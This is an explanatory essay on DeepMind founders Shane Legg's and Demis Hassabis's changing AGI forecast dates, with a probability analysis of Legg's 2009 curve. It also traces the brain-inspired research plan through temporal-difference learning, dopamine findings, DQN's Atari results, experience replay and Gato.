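# DeepMind's brain-inspired plan for AGI and its forecast dates after the rise of language models

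## What did DeepMind's founders set out to build, and by when?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and now runs it as Google DeepMind. From the start, the founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. They expected it to come from programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards, aided by algorithms that neuroscientists were finding in the brain.

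Most of the field's progress since about 2020 has come from very large neural networks that learn to predict text, rather than from the brain-inspired approach the founders planned. Legg's forecast has barely changed despite this. At the end of 2009 he gave 2028 as the average of his expectations, and he still gives even odds or better for about that year. Hassabis's estimates have varied more, but he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. We need to know exactly what each man forecast, and when, to judge whether the dates have held for good reasons or by luck.

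### The founders and their plan

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games in the 1990s and then retrained as a neuroscientist. Legg is a computer scientist whose 2008 doctoral thesis proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence. By the end of 2009 he was working among theoretical neuroscientists at University College London's Gatsby Unit. Suleyman was the entrepreneur of the three. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, a post on DeepMind's website, Hassabis (2019) gave the company's mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". He also credited Suleyman with a key part in getting the company started and announced Suleyman's departure, so the forecasts that matter here are Legg's and Hassabis's.

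In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind's two-step business plan to the few venture capitalists then in Britain: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said they were confused, but the founders meant it literally. Solving intelligence meant building AGI and, ideally, learning along the way what intelligence is and how human minds produce creativity, dreams and consciousness. For Hassabis, "everything else" meant the large open questions of science and medicine. He had concluded that there were too many for one lifetime, so it made sense to build a tool that would help with all of them.

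DeepMind started with little money. Hassabis put the original funding at a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, its name first appeared in public as a small logo on Hassabis's opening slide at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly because he wanted one minute with the investor Peter Thiel.

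AGI was not a respectable goal at the time. Legg wrote in a comment on a 2009 blog post that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. In an episode excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he recalled that the whole notion had been "lunatic fringe" a dozen years earlier. People in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, though some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

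### What the terms mean

The founders do not use "AGI" in quite the same sense. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg defined it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more. He would first require the machine to match human performance on a very broad set of tests. People would then search for any cognitive task that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they searched hard and found none, Legg would accept that AGI had probably arrived, even if some undiscovered gap remained in principle.

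Hassabis has a stricter definition of AGI. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he wants the full range of human cognitive abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein had done by 1915. Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail that test. Both men name the same year, which makes the difference between their definitions easy to overlook.

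DeepMind's founders built the company on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. They tested it early on with Pong, the 1970s video game with two bats and a ball. The program received the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, and nobody told it what a bat was or where the ball was heading. Broadly, such a program tries movements, and when it wins a point, the learning rule raises the value of the movements that led up to it. A program that never scores has no success to learn from, and Hassabis told the Stanford audience that this one kept losing 21–0 for some months. He began to wonder whether they had started the company ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and later it began winning games.

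A language model, by contrast, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. During training, the computer compares the network's prediction with the word the writer used, then adjusts the network's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make that word slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of word fragments, which Legg described to Patel as more data than a person can experience in a lifetime. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no consistent tendency to be helpful or correct.

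Post-training supplies that tendency. In one common version, people rate the model's answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that earn high ratings. In another, the reward depends on a result that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem or whether a program runs. When language models took over, reinforcement learning went from being the whole method to being its later stage.

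Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters while keeping much the same method. It matters for forecasting because people can project how much computing power the world is likely to have in a given year, but nobody can project when a scientific insight will come.

### The dates

Just before DeepMind was founded, Legg wrote in his annual review of his own predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), that for ten years he had expected "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. This time he tried to set out his beliefs more systematically, because a single year was not enough to describe them. His mode, the most likely year, was still about 2025. His mean, the probability-weighted average, was 2028, because he allowed some chance of arrival between 2030 and 2040. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He added that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when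 it did.

Carl Shulman objected to the narrowness of that range in a comment under the post. He wrote that people with comparable knowledge did not cluster around the same years, and that anyone 90% sure of an eighteen-year window should explain why the others were wrong. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields gave estimates roughly like his, but granted that this was quite likely a biased selection. About Tenenbaum he wrote "Let's hope that he's right", and added that, as far as he recalled, Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to do much for AGI.

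At the end of 2011 Legg kept his forecast but expressed it as a probability distribution. In the passage that Patel read back to him twelve years later, he described a log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that nothing such as a nuclear war intervened. He also predicted a cruder "proto-AGI" within eight years. In the February 2022 podcast he was less precise, saying he had always felt that the odds were about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish". By October 2023 he had returned to 2028, giving a 50% chance of AGI by then.

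In December 2025 Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for what he called "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including exceptional feats, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. The most recent figure has the weakest sourcing. An item on the news aggregator Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at about 65%.

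Hassabis's dates are harder to establish. TIME's 2024 profile *Demis Hassabis* reported that in 2010 he had a twenty-year plan that would end in AGI, which implies 2030, but this is a recollection from fourteen years later. On the 20VC podcast in 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he attributed the twenty-year estimate to his co-founder Legg, saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, and judged the company "pretty much on track".

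Hassabis does not seem to have held to 2030 in between. In March 2022 he told the DeepMind podcast that he would not be very surprised to see AGI "in the next decade or two", or between about 2032 and 2042. By May 2023, he was saying that it might be only a few years off, perhaps within a decade (Fortune, 2023). *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), from the French news site 24matins, gives his later forecasts as five to ten years when he spoke to Axios in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 that October. The October estimate comes from an interview with Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reported. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said there. Kanchwala cautions that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis was saying early in 2026, so the exact sequence is open to dispute, but his forecasts clearly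 moved to earlier dates.

| When | Who | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI: mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 | *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* |
| 2010, as recalled in 2024 | Hassabis | Twenty-year plan (about 2030) | TIME |
| December 2011 | Legg | Human-level AGI: log-normal curve, mode 2025, mean 2028 | Patel |
| February 2022 | Legg | Even odds around "2030-ish" | *DeepMind: The Podcast* |
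| March 2022 | Hassabis | Next decade or two (about 2032–2042) | *DeepMind: The Podcast* |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | A few years, maybe within a decade (by about 2033) | Fortune |
| October 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | Patel |
| December 2025 | Legg | Minimal AGI: 50% by 2028; full AGI three to six years after minimal | The Decoder |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years (about 2030–2035) | 24matins |
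| Earlier in 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years (about 2029–2031) | Kanchwala |
| 2026 | Hassabis | "Very good chance" within five years (by about 2031) | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, plus or minus a year | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years (2028 or 2029) | Kanchwala |
| November 2026 | Legg | About 65% before 2028 | Digg, second-hand |

Only Legg's date has stayed fixed, apart from a shift of a couple of years in 2022. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis cut about six years off the far end of his range. His remark about being on track is true of the 2030 estimate, but he did not hold that estimate throughout.

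### How an unchanged date hides a changed forecast

Legg has used 2028 for two different estimates. In 2009 it was the mean of his probability distribution for when AGI would arrive. In 2023 it was the median, the year by which he gave AGI even odds of arriving. Because Legg named the shape of his 2009 distribution, one can calculate how far apart its mean and median were.

A log-normal curve suits a waiting time, which cannot be negative and may be very long. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, so the wait itself has mode exp(μ − σ²), median exp(μ) and mean exp(μ + σ²/2).

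Legg did not say from what moment he was counting, so this lognormal fit assumes the start of 2010. It also assumes that "2025" and "2028" mean the beginnings of those years. The mode is then 15 years and the mean 18. Dividing the mean by the mode eliminates μ and leaves exp(1.5σ²) = 18/15 = 1.2, so σ² is ln(1.2)/1.5, or about 0.122, and σ is about 0.35. The median is 15 × exp(0.122), or roughly 16.9 years. On his original figures, Legg's even-odds date was therefore early December 2026, about a year before 2028.

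Legg's 90% range, 2018 to 2036, was not used to fit the curve, so it can serve as a check. Cutting 5% off each end of the fitted curve gives a later range, from the middle of 2019 to early 2040. Most of the mismatch comes from choosing the range this way. On a lopsided curve, the shortest 90% range includes more of the early years, where the curve is high, and less of the long tail. Here it runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, within about a year and a half of Legg's dates. He wrote of a "90% credibility region", which could mean either kind of range. The curve he named in 2011 therefore seems a fair description of what he believed in 2009.

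Each year that passes without AGI rules out part of a curve like this, and the remaining probability must be spread over later dates. Suppose that AGI had not arrived by 25 November 2026, when 16.9 years had passed. The curve places 49.7% of its probability before that date and 50.3% after it, including 7.2% between that date and the start of 2028. Dividing 7.2 by 50.3 shows that the old forecast now implies a 14% chance of AGI before 2028. The figure attributed to Legg is 65%, so his odds have moved from six to one against to nearly two to one on, an elevenfold change.

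The same calculation for his other statements shows when the change happened. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the table covers both readings.

| Date of statement | Old curve: before start of 2028 | Old curve: before end of 2028 | Old curve: even-odds date | Legg's stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 57% | 63% | December 2026 | None for 2028 |
| October 2023 | 40% | 49% | Early 2029 | 50% by 2028 |
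| December 2025 | 24% | 35% | Late 2030 | 50% by 2028 (minimal AGI) |
| November 2026 | 14% | 26% | Mid-2031 | About 65% before 2028 |

Legg's October 2023 forecast of 2028 was close to what his 2009 curve would have given if updated only for the fact that AGI had not yet arrived, especially if he meant the end of 2028. So nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, his forecast gave little sign that he thought progress had sped up. The same update would now give even odds of AGI by the middle of 2031. But Legg kept saying 2028 as that year approached, which means he was raising his estimate of near-term progress each year while keeping the same date.

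The result hardly depends on the exact dates used. Counting from the beginning of 2012, when he had just restated the curve, changes the 14% to 15%, and taking each named year at its midpoint leaves it at 14%. The result depends more on the 65%, which is a second-hand figure. The December 2025 statement is better documented and shows a gap in the same direction, but a smaller one, with 50% compared to somewhere between 24% and 35%.

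Legg's early figures do not all lie on one curve. In a written interview of the same period, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Those three points also fall almost exactly on a log-normal curve counting from 2010, but a much wider one, with a median of 2028 and σ of about 0.63. It leaves a tenth of the probability beyond 2050, where the narrower curve leaves less than a hundredth. The wider curve is also much closer to what Shulman's objection called for. It implies only about 7% for arrival between late November 2026 and the start of 2028, and for October 2023 it implies between 25% and 30%. If it better reflects what Legg believed, he had already revised upwards by 2023, and his whole revision is larger than the narrower curve implies.

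### From "human-level" to "minimal"

Some of the rise may reflect an easier target rather than evidence about progress. The 2009 post does not define "roughly human level AGI". The phrase could describe a machine that does what an ordinary person can do, or one that matches the best that people have done, which is a much higher standard. The Decoder's account of the December 2025 interview places new scientific theories and composing symphonies at that higher standard, under full AGI.

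Legg's date has held if his original target was what he now calls minimal AGI, but it has slipped to 2031–2034, three to six years after 2028, if he meant something closer to full AGI. The first reading seems more natural. The word "roughly" does not suggest Einstein's level, and the definition he gave Patel in 2023, two years before the interview in which he used the word "minimal", was already based on what people can typically do. But nothing in the post excludes the second reading, so anyone scoring the 2009 forecast will have to choose between the two.

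The definition of AGI also affects how far the two founders agree. Hassabis's AGI, which would have to pass the Einstein Test, resembles Legg's full AGI much more than his minimal one. Legg's figures from December 2025 put full AGI in the early 2030s, while Hassabis has, since October 2026, expected his version by 2028 or 2029. On comparable definitions, Hassabis now has the earlier forecast, although Legg is the one known for predicting an early date.

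## What was the brain-inspired plan, and what did it produce?

Hassabis and Legg each described a route to AGI at about the time they first forecast when it would arrive. Both expected engineers to learn from the brain which algorithms to look for, but neither wanted to copy it cell by cell.

### Three versions of the plan

*A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published by The Kurzweil Library on 12 August, previewed the talk Hassabis gave at the Singularity Summit two days later. He had taken his doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He was interested in systems neuroscience, which studies the brain's algorithms and large-scale organisation rather than the details of its cells. For example, a systems neuroscientist might study the rule a rat follows when it revises its expectation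 of food, but not the chemistry involved. Hassabis expected to implement such rules quite differently in silicon, which has different constraints. He thought whole-brain emulation, simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce what it does, was at least 50 years away from producing AGI.

Hassabis acknowledged that nobody had a good algorithm for getting from perception, such as seeing an image, to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. Researchers at University College London were studying the problem with brain imaging and recordings from single cells, and he planned to build the algorithms they found into an AGI system. The best brain-inspired algorithm he could point to was HMAX, a visual recognition system that Tomaso Poggio had developed at MIT.

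Legg had published a fuller sketch about eight months earlier, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He wrote that, at a high level, the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It represented perception and action in layers that covered longer and longer stretches of time, it timed movements precisely, and it had a reinforcement learning system underneath. This system had a model-free mode, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, and a model-based mode, which uses an internal model of the world to predict consequences. Leading experts told Legg they already had a pretty good idea how the system worked.

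Legg was much less hopeful about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception and thought. He suspected that the neuroscientists studying it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the gap within ten years with generative models, which learn the structure of their data well enough to produce more of it. So he took the outline of his design from the brain and left the hardest component to engineers. His guess was better than the phrase "brain-inspired" suggests, since a language model is a generative model of text, though not one of the types he listed.

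In the comments under the post, Legg explained that neuroscience was worth following because each finding is a hint, and as hints accumulate, the space that is sure to contain a working design shrinks exponentially. If every hint halved the space, ten of them would leave about a thousandth of it. This holds as long as the hints are correct and independent. But they only narrow the search for one working design, the brain's own, and they aren't evidence that other designs are harder to find.

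Seven years later, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) made the same argument more carefully in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the space of possible designs is vast, that working ones are probably rare, and that the brain is the only proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. They thought neuroscience could inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones. If a known algorithm turns out to exist in the brain as well, engineers have a reason to keep working on it even when its results disappoint.

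The three documents overlap only partly in the components they cover.

| Component | Legg, end of 2009 | Hassabis, August 2010 | Hassabis and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Layered processing over time; how the cortex does it unknown | Good visual recognition; no route from images to concepts | Human-level object recognition on hard tests; an infant's grasp of objects, space and number mostly missing |
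| Reward learning | Largely understood | Not discussed | Expert play at Atari games and Go, but only after a great deal of experience |
| Memory | Not discussed | How people acquire knowledge unknown | Early versions of episodic and working memory; forgetting old tasks while learning new ones still a serious problem |
| Imagination and planning | Brain has both model-based and model-free modes | Not discussed | Search works in Go; no general way to learn a rich model of the world and plan with it |
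| Transfer to new tasks | Brain seems to reward conceptual learning | Abstract knowledge unsolved | Early successes; how people and animals do it unknown |

Language is missing from all three lists of open problems.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Neuroscience and computer science agreed best about reward learning. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A program could wait until the end of a game and then revise all its predictions, but temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction as soon as the next one is available. Let V(s) be the future reward that the program predicts in situation s. When it moves to the next situation, s′, and collects a reward r, it makes this change:

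V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the latest estimate and the one before it. The learning rate α sets how much of the error to correct in each update. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a light comes on, a tone follows, and then a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Every prediction starts at 0, with α set to 0.5 and γ to 1. The light comes without warning, so the prediction just before it stays at 0.

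| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The error moves back from the juice to the earliest reliable sign of it. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at the moment it was expected is 0 − 1, or −1.

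Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. They fire in a burst when juice comes unexpectedly. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts juice, the burst moves to the cue, and firing drops below its normal rate if the expected juice does not come. In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed that these cells signal errors in predicting future rewards. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, journals rejected an earlier paper on the idea seven times before it came out in 1996. Legg was close to this research because Peter Dayan, a co-author of the 1997 paper, was his supervisor when he wrote the 2009 post.

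The dopamine finding came too late to be the source of the algorithm. As Hassabis and colleagues recount, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were working on temporal-difference methods by 1981, with experiments on animal conditioning in mind. They were particularly interested in how an animal comes to value a signal that predicts only another signal, as the light in the example predicts the tone. By 1995 Gerald Tesauro had used the method to build a superhuman backgammon program. So animal behaviour inspired the algorithm, and the brain recordings later validated it. Legg also used the recordings as validation. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he answered that the brain's use of it was a good hint that they were wrong.

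### DQN, the Atari player

DeepMind first became widely known for combining this kind of learning with a deep neural network, one with several layers. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Its only inputs were the screen image, the score, the list of possible actions and a signal that the game had ended.

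DQN predicts a value for each action. Q(s, a) stands for the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. The program moves each prediction towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. This is the temporal-difference idea again, in a version known as Q-learning. The learning loop has five steps:

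1. The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images, so that the input shows which way things are moving.
2. The network converts the stack into one number for each joystick action, its predicted value.
3. The program takes the action with the highest number, or sometimes a random action in order to explore. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
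4. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory that holds the latest million frames.
5. It draws 32 of these stored experiences at random and adjusts the network so that its predictions for them move closer to their targets.

Steps 4 and 5 are experience replay. Without replay, the network would learn from each moment once, in order, and successive moments in a video game are nearly identical. The network's choices would also affect which examples it learned from next. If it came to favour moving left, most new examples would come from the left of the screen, which could entrench the habit or send the predictions out of control. Drawing at random from a large memory breaks up the sequence, smooths out these swings and lets the program use each experience many times.

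Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for every game, except for one setting in Space Invaders. To save computation, DQN chose an action only on every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so for that game the team used every third frame. The team compared DQN's results with random play and with a human expert's median score after about two hours on each game. In the last column below, random play counts as 0% and the expert as 100%.

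| Game | Random play | DQN average | Human expert | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DeepMind's program now achieved a near-perfect score on Pong, a game that had once seemed beyond it. Mnih and colleagues described its performance on Beam Rider as close to human, which overstates a result of 53%. They attributed the poor results on the last three games to the need for strategies that extend over long periods. DQN also needed far more practice than a person. Its ten million training frames amount to about 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed, or up to four times that if the count excludes the frames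 DQN skipped.

In February 2015 DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature*. It calculated its targets with a second copy of the network, which it updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift with every adjustment. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half of them. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks.

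By 2015 DeepMind's DQN could learn a wide range of games, but it had to learn each one from scratch. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. DQN therefore fell short of a milestone that Legg had suggested in the written interview from the time of his early forecasts. Asked what would put human-level machine intelligence within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one to another.

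### Where experience replay came from

DeepMind's researchers have given different accounts of replay's origin. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues credited it to a 1993 report on robots by the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin, justified it on statistical grounds, and did not mention the brain. Two years later Kumaran and Hassabis called it "neurobiologically inspired". They compared it to the way the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest and sleep. They reported that DQN's performance fell severely without replay. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact had "directly inspired" replay.

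The main theory they cite dates from 1995. It holds that the hippocampus records new events after a single exposure and then replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly. Mixing old experiences with new ones keeps the new from overwriting the old. But *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) had already tested experience replay as a way to speed up reinforcement learning, so the 1995 theory cannot have inspired the technique.

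It may still have persuaded DeepMind to use the technique. The company's founder had studied the hippocampus, so it would probably have noticed the resemblance early, and validation should lead to renewed work on a neglected algorithm. But the 2013 paper contains none of this reasoning. A later refinement, prioritised replay, has a similar history. It revisits some experiences more often than others, and Hassabis and colleagues compare it with the hippocampus's apparent preference for events that led to large rewards. Mnih and colleagues had already suggested something similar in 2013, modelled on a planning method that computer scientists had published in 1993.

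### A result that went the other way

In at least one case, the algorithm came first and neuroscientists then found something like it in the brain. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. If a cue leads to either 1 or 9 drops of juice with equal odds, the prediction settles at 5, even though the cue never leads to 5 drops. In 2017, DeepMind researchers found that game-playing programs did better when they learned the whole range of likely rewards.

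One way to do this is to run many predictors that respond differently to good and bad surprises. A predictor that responds equally to both settles at 5. One that adjusts three times as strongly to good surprises settles at 7, and one that adjusts three times as strongly to bad surprises settles at 3. Together, the predictors describe the spread as well as the average. The same reward can also be a good surprise for some predictors and a bad one for others, since 6 drops is more than the predictions of 3 and 5 but less than the prediction of 7.

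Will Dabney and colleagues, at DeepMind and Harvard, looked for this disagreement in dopamine neurons and published the result in *Nature* in January 2020. They analysed recordings from mice that had received rewards of varying size. Individual cells switched from below-normal to above-normal firing at different reward sizes, and cells with higher switching points responded more strongly to good surprises, as the theory requires. The researchers could use the cells' activity to roughly reconstruct the range of rewards on offer. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues at Harvard reported, also in *Nature*, that two types of cell in the mouse striatum, a major target of dopamine, mainly represent the upper and lower ends of the reward range.

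*Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argued more broadly that neuroscientists should pay more attention to this branch of AI. Until then, neuroscientists had mostly compared brains with networks trained to classify images. The dopamine result is good evidence that brains and successful programs sometimes arrive at similar solutions. But it gave DeepMind no new method, because the company's engineers had already adopted the algorithm for its high scores.

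### How much did neuroscience contribute?

A sceptic could question neuroscience's influence on these methods because replay is older than the memory theory that supposedly inspired it, and temporal-difference learning is older than its link to dopamine. Hassabis and colleagues also define neuroscience very broadly, to include psychology and the study of behaviour, which lets them count Sutton and Barto's work as one of its contributions. They concede that neuroscience has rarely provided finished solutions, but say it has more often raised useful questions about animal learning and given researchers initial clues to a mechanism.

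The best reply starts with neural networks themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods for training them, gave it on an October 2023 panel published online by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre for research on brains and machines. He said it was not at all plausible at first that a big network of simple units could do complicated things just by changing the strengths of its connections, and that people explored the idea only because the brain seemed to work that way. Researchers also borrowed smaller details from the brain. Two colleagues told Hinton that the smooth curve then standard in artificial neurons was a poor model of real ones, and that a simpler function, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, was much better. DQN uses this function. It also processes the screen with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image.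 Hassabis and colleagues trace key features of that design to recordings from the visual cortex in 1959. On this evidence, DQN owes more to neuroscience for its network than for its replay memory.

Hinton did not think the borrowing would continue. For 50 years he had believed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he told the panel that he no longer did. Digital networks can share what they learn between identical copies and seem to store more knowledge in fewer connections, so they may be a better form of intelligence that uses too much energy to have evolved. If he is right, validation is much less useful, because the brain's use of an algorithm is weaker evidence of what is best for a computer. He also disputed the claim that people learn from far less data, because it compared an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. A large language model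 that has already been trained, he said, comes much closer to the student when learning a new task.

Hassabis agreed with much of this. He defended neuroscience's contribution as a "soup of ideas" that included reinforcement learning, memory replay and episodic memory, and he still saw room for it to help with memory. But he said that cutting-edge AI had become heavy on engineering and was moving away from how the brain works, and that "perhaps the peak" of neuroscience's influence "has passed now". He said he had realised this four or five years earlier, in 2018 or 2019. In July 2017 he and his co-authors had predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, allowed for perhaps one to three more big ideas from the brain, but he said neuroscience had produced a giant set of facts and it was not at all obvious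 which of them mattered.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different periods. The large contributions, neural networks and learning from reward, were decades old by 2010 and available to any laboratory. DeepMind's plan differed in relying on new brain research to supply the missing algorithms, and that research seems to have supplied few. The clearest candidate is a method for protecting old skills while a network learns new ones, which borrows from findings about how synapses stabilise. Hassabis's 2010 interview centred on the problem of getting from perception to concepts. He later told the panel that researchers had found another way to do this, by training very large models on the internet.

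### The proto-AGI forecast

On the last day of 2011, Legg forecast an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language abilities, all essentially learned rather than programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

Vision was the easiest criterion. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues reported that artificial systems matched people on challenging object-recognition tasks. Neural networks did similarly well with sound, and could transcribe speech and generate a voice that was hard to tell from a real one. Movement was less advanced, but DeepMind had transferred skills from a simulated robot arm to a real one. In October 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand that had learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, with a conventional program choosing the moves. OpenAI's language model GPT-2,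 released in full in November 2019, wrote coherent paragraphs. All these systems had learned their skills from data or practice.

Progress was weakest on the last criterion, solving a range of simple problems, including new ones. GPT-2 performed badly on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as summarising and translating. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to its Go program AlphaGo, could master board games and Atari games with one algorithm, but had to be trained separately for each one.

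More importantly, Legg had described one system, and at the end of 2019 these abilities were spread across many. His forecast was about what he would see, so it failed as worded. It is fair to argue that the technology was far enough along for a determined team to have combined these abilities by then, and that nobody tried very hard.

The nearest match came in May 2022, more than two years late, when DeepMind announced Gato. With a single set of parameters, this network could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Hassabis called it "our most general agent" so far on Lex Fridman's podcast that year. Gato did not process sound, and it generally needed further training before it could do a new task. It was designed like a language model and learned to predict the next item in a recorded sequence, such as a piece of a word or a button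 press. Many of the recordings were of DeepMind's earlier reinforcement-learning programs performing tasks.

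## On what reasoning did the dates rest?

Legg forecast a date for AGI long before he had a plan based on the brain. TIME's September 2023 profile of him reports that he made the forecast more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland. He did not meet Hassabis until 2009.

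At the end of 2009, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that he had encountered far more neuroscience that year than ever before. By then he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, so what he had just learned about the brain cannot have been the source of the date. It does not seem to have moved the date much either. His most likely year was still 2025, and he attributed the later mean to more systematic arithmetic. Perhaps he found what he had expected, but if a year of new evidence left the forecast where it was, the forecast must have rested mainly on something else.

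Legg's accounts of when he first made his forecast differ slightly. His 2009 post dates it to ten years earlier, in 1999, but he told Patel that he formed his beliefs around 2001. According to TIME's profile, he already gave even odds of AGI by 2028 when he was a software engineer, whereas the 2009 post gives 2025 as his old prediction and 2028 as a new one. In every account, his first forecast came before his doctorate, his work in neuroscience and the founding of DeepMind. Hassabis's schedule is probably based on Legg's forecast too, since Hassabis has attributed the company's twenty-year estimate to him.

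### Computing power and data

Legg told Patel that he took from Kurzweil's book the claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. An algorithm that kept improving as it got more of both would therefore become more valuable every year, giving people a growing incentive to look for one. Finding one would make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. Legg concluded from these trends that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then and eventually lead to AGI.

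Legg did have all three ingredients in mind at the time, though this account describes the rise of language models so well that one may suspect him of tidying it up afterwards. In the 2009 post he gives his reasons at some length but does not mention the growth of data. A few weeks later, in *The Teenies* (Legg, 2010), a set of forecasts for the coming decade, he wrote that machine learning would grow in importance because of increasing quantities of data, more computer power and better algorithms. Neither post includes the comparison with a human lifetime, which points to the 2020s.

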